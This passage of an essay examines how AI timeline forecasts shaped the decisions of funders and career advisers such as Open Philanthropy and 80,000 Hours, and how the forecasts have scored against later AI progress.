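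The 30-year date also referred to a more extreme event than Yudkowsky's summary implies. Barnett replied that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Barnett's own median for that event was still around 2045.

### What the money was for

The reply that most directly addressed control over funding appears to be by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence, which is the leverage rule. He thought the organization's grants would have looked very different if it had simply done whatever was best assuming AI was more than 30 years away. He cited the 2016 post in which Karnofsky based the priority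 of AI partly on a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years.

Karnofsky, who says he oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, also replied and defended his published forecasts. In *Contradict my take*, he says he spent significant time then asking what the organization should do if it had ten years left, or five, or three. He writes that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action" and seemed a bold bet compared with what most people assumed.

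Karnofsky now gives more than a 50% chance by about 2031, and accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he denied that bad predictions prove bad decisions. A trader can decide well whether to buy a stock and how to hedge without working out the full range of future prices. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made his grants worse. Many of them wanted more alignment research and less policy work, and some treated the amount of money granted as a measure of success.

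He gave this testimony nine years after the first decisions, while defending his own record. The 2016 post is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone had accused him of anything. It confirms that an early date affected how much priority AI received, but not that early dates determined which grants he made.

The grants are limited evidence of how far funders depended on the median. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to launch CHAI, an academic center that trains doctoral students, work whose benefits take a decade or more to arrive. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI and received a board seat, which would be most valuable if OpenAI built AGI fairly soon. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a policy research center at Georgetown University, which made sense for almost any arrival date. Grant records list recipients and amounts but not the date a program officer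 had in mind, so Shlegeris's claim about the majority of the money remains an insider's impression. The mix of grants fits a funder planning for a range of dates better than one planning only for 2050.

MIRI is the case Yudkowsky knew best. According to a LessWrong commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million in 2016 and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that staff feared for their credibility. If so, concern for reputation cut the grant to a third of what it might have been, and a different median would not necessarily have raised it. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI much more, including $7.7 million in 2020, the year of Cotra's report.

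### Influence without a grant decision

Shlegeris's argument did not persuade Yudkowsky, who answered that a funder who says AI is probably far off and probably survivable, but pays for some papers just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good. Researchers know who pays them, and those with more alarming views may never get a grant. A late median could therefore do harm even if every grant were aimed at the early tail.

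Shah's experience counts against that. He once asked someone at Open Philanthropy, which was funding his center, for their opinion, and was frustrated when the person refused to give it in case grantees changed their views to match. He accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway. He also accepted that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but he attributed this more to its reputation for clear thinking than to its money.

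Yudkowsky cited forecasters as an example of people who tell a funder what it wants to hear. He wrote that an organization could hire superforecasters and get a 1% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter on LessWrong found that the forecast he probably meant, from the 2022 tournament, implied at least 5%. The same commenter had noted that superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, although Bio Anchors had publicly predicted a $1 billion run in 2025. People trying to please Open Philanthropy would have stayed closer to its numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that the forecasters had sensed a demand for disagreement on the cautious side, but he also became somewhat more inclined to accept the simpler explanation that they were honestly wrong.

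His ship analogy is a fair complaint about tone, but as an argument about decisions it works against him, since any passenger who multiplied a 10% chance of sinking within a week by the value of their life would get into a lifeboat. He needs evidence that listeners relaxed when they heard "10%". Open Philanthropy's publications may have had that effect on some people, or they may have persuaded others who would have ignored a forecast of near-certain doom. Nobody in the discussion produced data on how audiences reacted.

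Davidson's compute model, which gave much shorter timelines, came out about two months after ChatGPT. A contributor who helped build it wrote on LessWrong that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson then spent a year on features, feedback and checks. This account weakens the suspicion that Open Philanthropy held back earlier dates until they became respectable, though the public had only the later date during that year.

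### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders offered money to anyone who could show that their probabilities were wrong. The FTX Future Fund was the first, in September 2022, with prizes of up to $1.5 million. The probabilities it published for people to challenge included a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100.

The fund did not state a median, but if the probability rises evenly between the two dates, it reaches 50% around 2086. That is later than the median in Bio Anchors or in any of the AI Impacts surveys' HLMI forecasts. AI was still one of the fund's main areas, so a late median did not stop this funder from treating AI as urgent. The prize rules also emphasized the earlier date, since an entrant could win by shifting the probability for 2043 far enough in either direction.

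FTX collapsed two months later, before the fund could judge the entries. In 2023, Open Philanthropy took up the idea with a $225,000 contest on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Yudkowsky wrote that all the money went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk, which he thought anyone could have predicted. He cited the result as proof of a bureaucracy that only pretends to welcome challenge.

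He was right about the direction. But only one of the six winning essays was mainly about dates. In it, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Long-term real interest rates were not high enough to suggest that investors held such beliefs. The other winners argued that catastrophe was less likely than many people feared. Quintin Pope, for example, disputed an analogy between AI training and human evolution, and David Wheaton thought AI systems were very unlikely to become deceptive by default.

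The contest is therefore better evidence of which arguments about danger the judges liked than of their timelines. It may also be weak evidence about grants, since one LessWrong commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy would never have run the contest if FTX had not started one and then collapsed, and that the staff weren't excited by the entries.

### How fast to spend

A foundation also has to decide how much to keep for later. Let *r* be the yearly return on its investments, *h* the chance that AI arrives during the coming year and makes unspent money useless for preparation, and *d* the yearly fall in what a dollar can achieve as the field fills up. Waiting a year is better when

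(1 + r)(1 − h)(1 − d) > 1.

If the foundation earns a 5% annual return and the chance of arrival between 2021 and 2036 is 10%, an average of 0.7% a year, it should wait to spend unless a dollar's usefulness is falling by more than about 4.1% a year. Doubling the chance to 20% lowers that threshold only to about 3.3%, because the yearly risk is still small compared with the return. Once the yearly chance gets close to 5%, spending now is better even if a dollar remains just as useful.

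The median matters more for how quickly the foundation spends its money than for which grants it chooses. A forecast of 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2060 implies a yearly chance of about 2.4% between those dates, more than three times the rate before 2036. A later median would lower that rate, so the foundation could spread its remaining money over more years.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much fuller model in 2022. In it, funders buy research and influence, with diminishing returns to each, while their remaining money earns interest. A program searches for the spending schedule that gives AGI the best chance of going well. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with the 3% at most that they estimated funders were spending. The range is wide because the results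 depend heavily on the inputs, but even 5% would have meant spending faster.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours committed more of its work than before to the possibility that AGI would arrive early. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced that the organization would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, and leave its existing material on other problems online. Its reasons were that AGI by 2030 was plausible, the risks were significant, and people had done fairly little to reduce them.

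None of these reasons relies on a median. "Plausible" by 2030 is a claim about the early tail, and the shortage of existing work is a reason to expect high leverage. The AI researchers' 2023 forecast would have supported the claim about 2030, since it put the chance by then between 10% and 25%. Wiblin's 2017 profile had used a chance of about 10% over the next 10 to 20 years. In 2025, the researchers' forecast implied at least that chance within five years, so even an adviser who trusted only surveys had reason for more urgency.

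Some readers objected when 80000_Hours and Bowerman (2025) posted the announcement to the Effective Altruism Forum as *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. A newcomer to the movement wrote in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the change might be justified, but criticized the lack of transparency and consultation. According to the newcomer, roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI, and older material might not be promoted. Others worried that the organization would lose credibility if AI progress plateaued, and suggested a separate brand for AI careers so that the original could keep advising people on every cause.

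The objection most directly about timelines came from a forum user called untanglerfish, who argued that 80,000 Hours should commit in advance to reversing the change if the short timelines that had prompted it proved false. The user proposed triggers such as AI investment falling below a stated sum or AI failing to reach a stated benchmark by 2030.

Specific triggers for changing plans are better than waiting to see whether AGI arrives. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance, another gives it 5%, and an observer considers each equally likely to be right. If 2030 passes without AGI, the observer's confidence in the 25% forecast should fall only from 50% to 44%, because both forecasters thought AGI would probably not arrive by then. An adviser who acts on the chance of early AGI has to expect the date to pass without it, and needs some other way to notice a mistake.

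Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours responded to the worry that a group pursuing one goal for long enough may lose sight of the good it set out to do. She agreed there were some concerning signs, but she had also met AI safety workers who questioned the prevailing view of what to do. She wanted more research on cause prioritization, and thought it would be hard to stay open to changing course while working with enough focus to be effective.

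### Careers across a wide range of dates

Career advice often starts from "a timeline" of so many years. In a forum comment, Alex Lawsen wrote that he thought it close to indefensible to have a single timeline instead of a distribution. He complained that people quote medians as shorthand and then argue as if the median were the whole distribution. He thought that moving a median by two years changes the probability of AGI arriving before any given date by only a few percentage points.

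That holds for a wide forecast but not for a narrow one. The AI researchers' 2023 forecast takes 15 years to rise from 25% to 50%, so a two-year shift changes the probability in that stretch by about three percentage points. The Metaculus forecast from the second half of 2026 rises by the same amount in less than three years, so a two-year shift changes the probability by nearly 19 points. Someone who trusts Metaculus has more reason to care about small movements in the median.

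Ord's essay for Forethought starts from the premise that timeline forecasts should be wide. He argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, nobody should have a narrow range, because that means assuming that one's peers seldom see the question more clearly. Even Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 team, whom many readers associate with one year, has a broad forecast. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his distribution peaks in 2028, has a median of 2030 and gives a 10% chance to dates more than 25 years away. Ord reads it as putting 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

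If advanced AI arrives late, people need to do different work as well as slower work. Ord suggests that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a Chinese chip industry that export controls helped to create, and voters angry about unemployment. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Plans tailored to today's companies and politicians would lose much of their value, and people who had staked their reputations on failed predictions would lose much of their credibility. He recommends being slower to compromise one's values to please whoever is currently in charge, and spending less time on the daily AI news.

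Ord also estimates how much short timelines reduce the value of a long project. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before a new book has an effect, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If it was originally twice as valuable as the next best option, it would still lead by 1.6 to 1. Safety work is also more neglected now than it will be later, which favors doing something useful immediately. If that made the quicker option 50% more valuable, the book would lead by only 1.6 to 1.5. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after these adjustments.

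Ord takes his favorable cases from his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked these successes afterward, and many organizations and would-be fields from the same years came to nothing. But they still show that some of the most useful work took a decade to mature, during a period when several people he knew expected AGI within about a decade.

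Funders can act on a forecast that spans a wide range of dates more easily than individuals can. A foundation can pay for both policy advice this year and doctorates that finish in 2032, but a 22-year-old has to choose between policy work and a doctorate. Ord therefore addresses much of his advice to funders, career advisers and movement builders, who influence the overall mix of short-term and long-term work.

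## Whether the resulting conclusions were too slow or too fast

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor have not arrived, so nobody can yet measure the error in the survey medians. But AI Impacts also asked researchers about dozens of smaller achievements, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and enough of these have happened to show which way the forecasts tended to miss. Funders and advisers could have made good or bad decisions regardless of how accurate the forecasts were.

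### School essays, poker and Angry Birds

The surveys asked when each task would be "feasible", which Grace and colleagues define as the time when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander checked the dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys for 32 tasks against what AI had done by 2023. The table lists some of these tasks.

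| Task | 50% date in 2016 survey | 50% date in 2022 survey | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
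| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 respondents did well. By Alexander's count, they dated six tasks too early and six too late, so they showed no general bias toward optimism or pessimism. They named the right year for history essays, which he doubts most journalists or technology executives would have done. AI's continued failure to master Angry Birds was the only outcome outside the range they were 90% sure of. Even that may not be a real miss, because the question was about feasibility and no leading laboratory has much reason to build an Angry Birds champion.

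The 2022 respondents did far worse. AI had reached nine of the tasks by the time Alexander wrote, all of them before the 50% date. Researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already done some of the tasks when the survey began. Researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, four years after it first did so, and to beat a poker champion in 2027, eight years after a program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion.

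Respondents may have assumed that a question about something AI could already do meant something harder. Alexander tested this with five tasks that nobody had achieved at the time of the survey but that ChatGPT could do when it came out a few months later. Researchers had expected these tasks to take four to ten years, about as long as they gave for other hard tasks.

His comparison overstates the failure somewhat. Every date forecast in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so in 2023 no task could yet count as late. His judges were also generous to ChatGPT. They ruled that it could answer factual questions better than an expert, although the survey described a system that finds its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT could not do at its launch. But his table for 2016 counts two tasks as achieved, transcribing accented speech and filming a scene from a new angle, that his table for 2022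 leaves open. Counting them as achieved in both tables would raise the number of early arrivals from nine to eleven.

Alexander suspects that many respondents estimated how far away a task felt instead of predicting a date. If a fairly hard task always sounds about six years away, people will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then does it in 2023, the first forecast looks much better than the second, although both came from the same habit. This habit alone would have moved the typical task's date six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and it actually moved about half that. The 2016 success was therefore partly luck. Researchers in 2022 also had little idea which tasks would come first. The order they expected had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, where 1 would be a perfect match.

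The 2023 survey corrected only a little of this. Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year, while the HLMI date moved by 13 years. The contrast suggests that respondents did not estimate HLMI's arrival date by thinking through the tasks it includes, although distant dates also have more room to move. Karnofsky had made the same complaint when he called researchers' answers off the cuff.

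### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

Researchers had changed their minds most about mathematics. Between 2016 and 2022 they brought the date for publishable theorems forward by 29 years and the date for the Putnam contest by 24. In 2023 AI Impacts added a harder item, which required AI to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems "without more input from humans". The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million reward. In Grace and colleagues' chart this item comes after HLMI, which implies a 50% date later than 2047. Todd reports that in the next wave, in December 2024, the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054.

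It took less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

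There is some room to argue about whether both results meet the survey's condition on human input. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists them among problems resolved "with substantial help from AI systems", which implies that people contributed too. The Riemann proof may fail a strict reading of the condition because Alpöge worked on it alongside Claude. The Navier–Stokes result fits better. Awan points to the human research that came before it, but the survey ruled out further human help, not earlier publications. Even someone who rejects both proofs would have to believe that AI will need human guidance on such problems for decades to find 2054 reasonable.

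Other forecasters gave much earlier dates, though for slightly different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert in 2025 saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. Metaculus user isinlor asked in 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* In late 2025 or afterward, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%.

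These forecasts look much better than 2054, but all of them gave a low chance of success as early as it came. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within 30 years implies about a 4% chance within the 21 months it actually took. The expert panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 7% between its forecast and September 2026. Todd, who had argued for short timelines, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

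Mathematicians were also surprised when OpenAI announced on October 6 that its models had solved a long list of open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned that the solutions to two very different problems used a favorite technique that Sauer had thought of as a personal trick. So people who knew the subject matter and professional forecasters made the same error as the surveys, although advisers had suspected it was peculiar to people who know AI but lack forecasting skill.

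The October results also make the 2037 date for publishable theorems look late. AI has not clearly met that milestone, because it requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and mathematicians had already posed these problems.

A skeptic can always find another unmet condition of this kind. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even the most skeptical computer science academics would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He objects to people who now say that this was never the real test. The survey items are useful partly because AI Impacts wrote down the conditions before anyone knew the outcome.

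### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though only slightly. Someone who had assumed that whatever those leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

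| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
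| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd predicted higher scores than most forecasters on both benchmarks, but his predictions were still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that scores on a steady logarithmic trend keep doubling, so a rise from 10% to 20% is the same size step as a rise from 2% to 4%.

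The benchmark result depends on which problems and models someone counts. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one batch of LiveCodeBench Pro problems, well below the 53% Todd cited, though either score beats his forecast a year early. A bigger limitation is that most of these questions concern things AI companies were working hard to improve. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

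Todd judges company leaders more kindly than others do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026, four of them as misses. Three of the misses came from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, including Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions and scores each as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd asks how late the predictions were, which is more useful to a funder because a year's delay would seldom change a grant, but the site's count is a better guide to how often a leader's stated date can be trusted.

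AI 2027, the best-known forecast of rapid progress, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and in July they raised that to about 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario has AI advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. They calculated that this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 if the 65% pace continued, though they expected progress to slow somewhat. Their revenue forecast, however, was too low. According to Todd, AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

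Superforecasters had made an even plainer mistake in the 2022 tournament, when they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Altman said in April 2023 that training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, had cost more than $100 million. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about three before 2024 had begun. In the simple compute model, a single threefold error in spending moves the date by only about a year. The error matters more if it comes from expecting spending to keep growing slowly, because it then compounds, as the errors in Cotra's growth rates did.

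Alexander also reports a comparison Vasco Grilo made using 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often things had happened before, but by a smaller margin on the 56 questions about AI (0.88) than overall (1.25). That could mean AI is harder to predict, or only that Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

### What nobody can score yet

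None of these results shows that 2047 is too late for HLMI. The TOP100 group's median date for a 10% chance was 2024, and the 2016 survey's forecast reached 10% in 2025. Both years passed without HLMI, an outcome that was 90% likely under these forecasts.

Many of the clearest misses concern proofs, code and benchmark questions, whose answers someone can check, whereas much paid work has no answer key.

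This matters for how far the error in mathematics carries over to HLMI. If Tᵢ is the year when AI masters task *i*, then HLMI arrives with the slowest of them:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

The date for HLMI depends on the last task AI masters, so moving the date for mathematics 28 years earlier changes it only if mathematics was last. Researchers seem to have thought it nearly was, since they expected AI to do everything human workers do before it solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations. AI has instead solved such a problem first. A respondent who placed HLMI late because mathematics looked so hard should now move the date earlier, but one who was thinking of plumbing or hospital management has much less reason to, unless AI that does research soon speeds up progress on those tasks as well.

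Progress could also slow. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a long-running Stanford study of AI concluded in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Such limits are hard to see in the results Todd scored, which ran to September, but they could affect progress over the next few years.

In 2023 Alexander warned readers not to treat a forecast's unreliability as a reason to shift it in the direction they already favored. His own best guess was that AI able to do anything people can do would arrive between 2033 and 2063. Most of the errors scored since then have been predictions that AI would progress more slowly than it did, which is a good reason to expect it to do checkable work, such as programming and mathematics, sooner than researchers predicted in the surveys. But nobody has shown that their forecasts were too slow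 for other kinds of work, so moving those forecasts earlier as well would repeat the mistake Alexander warned about.

### A wrong date and a wrong decision

Suppose a funder has to choose one year, *m*, by which to be ready. Each year that AI arrives before *m* costs *s*, because the preparation comes too slowly. Each year that it arrives after *m* costs *f*, because the funder moved too fast and gave up other good uses of the money. If F is the forecast's probability of arrival by a given year, the expected cost is lowest when

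F(m) = f / (s + f).

A funder should plan for the median year only if being too slow and being too fast are equally harmful. In the 2023 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), that year is 2047. If being too slow is three times as harmful, the funder should plan for 2032, the year by which the forecast gives a 25% chance of HLMI. If it is nine times as harmful, the funder should plan for 2027, when the chance is 10%.

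A funder can therefore be wrong about the median by decades and still plan sensibly. The Metaculus forecast from the second half of 2026 reaches 50% in 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date, but the two 25% dates are only four years apart. A funder with a perfect forecast will still prepare at the wrong time if they misjudge *s* and *f*, and nobody has measured either. The formula also assumes that each extra year early or late does as much harm as the one before, which is unlikely. Being a year late may do little harm while governments are undecided, but a great deal if they have just passed a law that will last for decades.

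Some decisions depend little on exactly when transformative AI is expected. One was the decision to found GovAI, which researches how to govern AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the organization began ten years earlier on the premise that AI would probably transform the world "in the coming decades". A founder could have held that view with a median forecast for transformative AI of 2035 or 2060. The premise was speculative at the time, and GovAI now describes 2025 as its most productive year for research. The example is a favorable one, since failed organizations do not publish annual reports, but it shows that someone could start the right work early without expecting AI soon.

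An overly early date can lead to a useful decision too. In 2017 Ord polled staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, and one of them gave a median date of 2024 for AGI. A student who believed that forecast and went straight into safety research would have been wrong about the date, but would have had nine years of experience by 2026, when many more people wanted such experience.

### The costs of each mistake

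| Possible cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Too slow: funding grew late | One model's estimate |
| Too slow: policy work grew late | Experts agree that governments are behind, but the cause is only argued |
| Too fast: careers moved from other causes | The change in advice is documented, the harm is only argued |
| Too fast: rushed or worse grants | Only argued |
| Too fast: abandoned long projects | One person's testimony of a near miss |
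| Too fast: lost credibility | Missed predictions are documented, the loss of trust is only argued |

Governments appear to be behind on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) reports that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything except that governments are failing to keep pace with AI.

That shows there was a lag but doesn't explain it. Legislators have their own reasons for moving slowly, and no source shows that they would have moved faster if effective altruist funders had expected AI sooner. GovAI plans to expand its presence in Washington in 2026, which might have been more useful a few years earlier, but this is suggestive at most.

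The main evidence that funding grew too late is Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model. By a rough estimate based on that model, funders were spending at least $20 million a year too little for every $1 billion of capital. This estimate concerns the pace of spending, which a late median could have slowed. To document the resulting harm, someone would have to find good proposals that a funder turned down or postponed because AI seemed far away. The testimony about Open Philanthropy's grants contains no clear case of this.

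On the other side, 80,000 Hours did redirect its new work toward AGI in 2025, and other causes presumably lost some recruits as a result. Nobody appears to have counted them or compared what they achieved with what they would have done elsewhere. The loss could be large. Suppose a donor moves $10 million from mosquito nets to safety research that turns out to be useless because AI arrives in 2060 in a form nobody foresaw. If nets save one life per $5,000, 2,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. This loss is easy to overlook because it falls on people with no connection to AI.

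Rushed grants are harder to find. Karnofsky thinks following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made his grants worse, but he is judging grants he did not make. Ord's testimony is more concrete, since he nearly gave up *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close.

Several early dates predicted for AGI have already passed, including Musk's of 2025, but no one has measured how much trust the forecasters lost. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, critics may wrongly remember effective altruists who gave it a 25% chance as having predicted that it would. Caution can also damage a reputation. Todd says many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype in his March 2025 article, but he now thinks the article underestimated the rate of progress.

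Moving too slowly is also harder for a foundation to undo than moving too fast. A foundation that has moved too fast can slow its spending and keep the money it has not yet granted, but one that has moved too slowly cannot go back and start a research field ten years earlier. The difference is smaller for individuals. A student who left a doctorate in 2025 to work on AI policy can return to it in 2031, six years older and probably with less funding. A student who stayed can move into policy after graduating, if there is still time.
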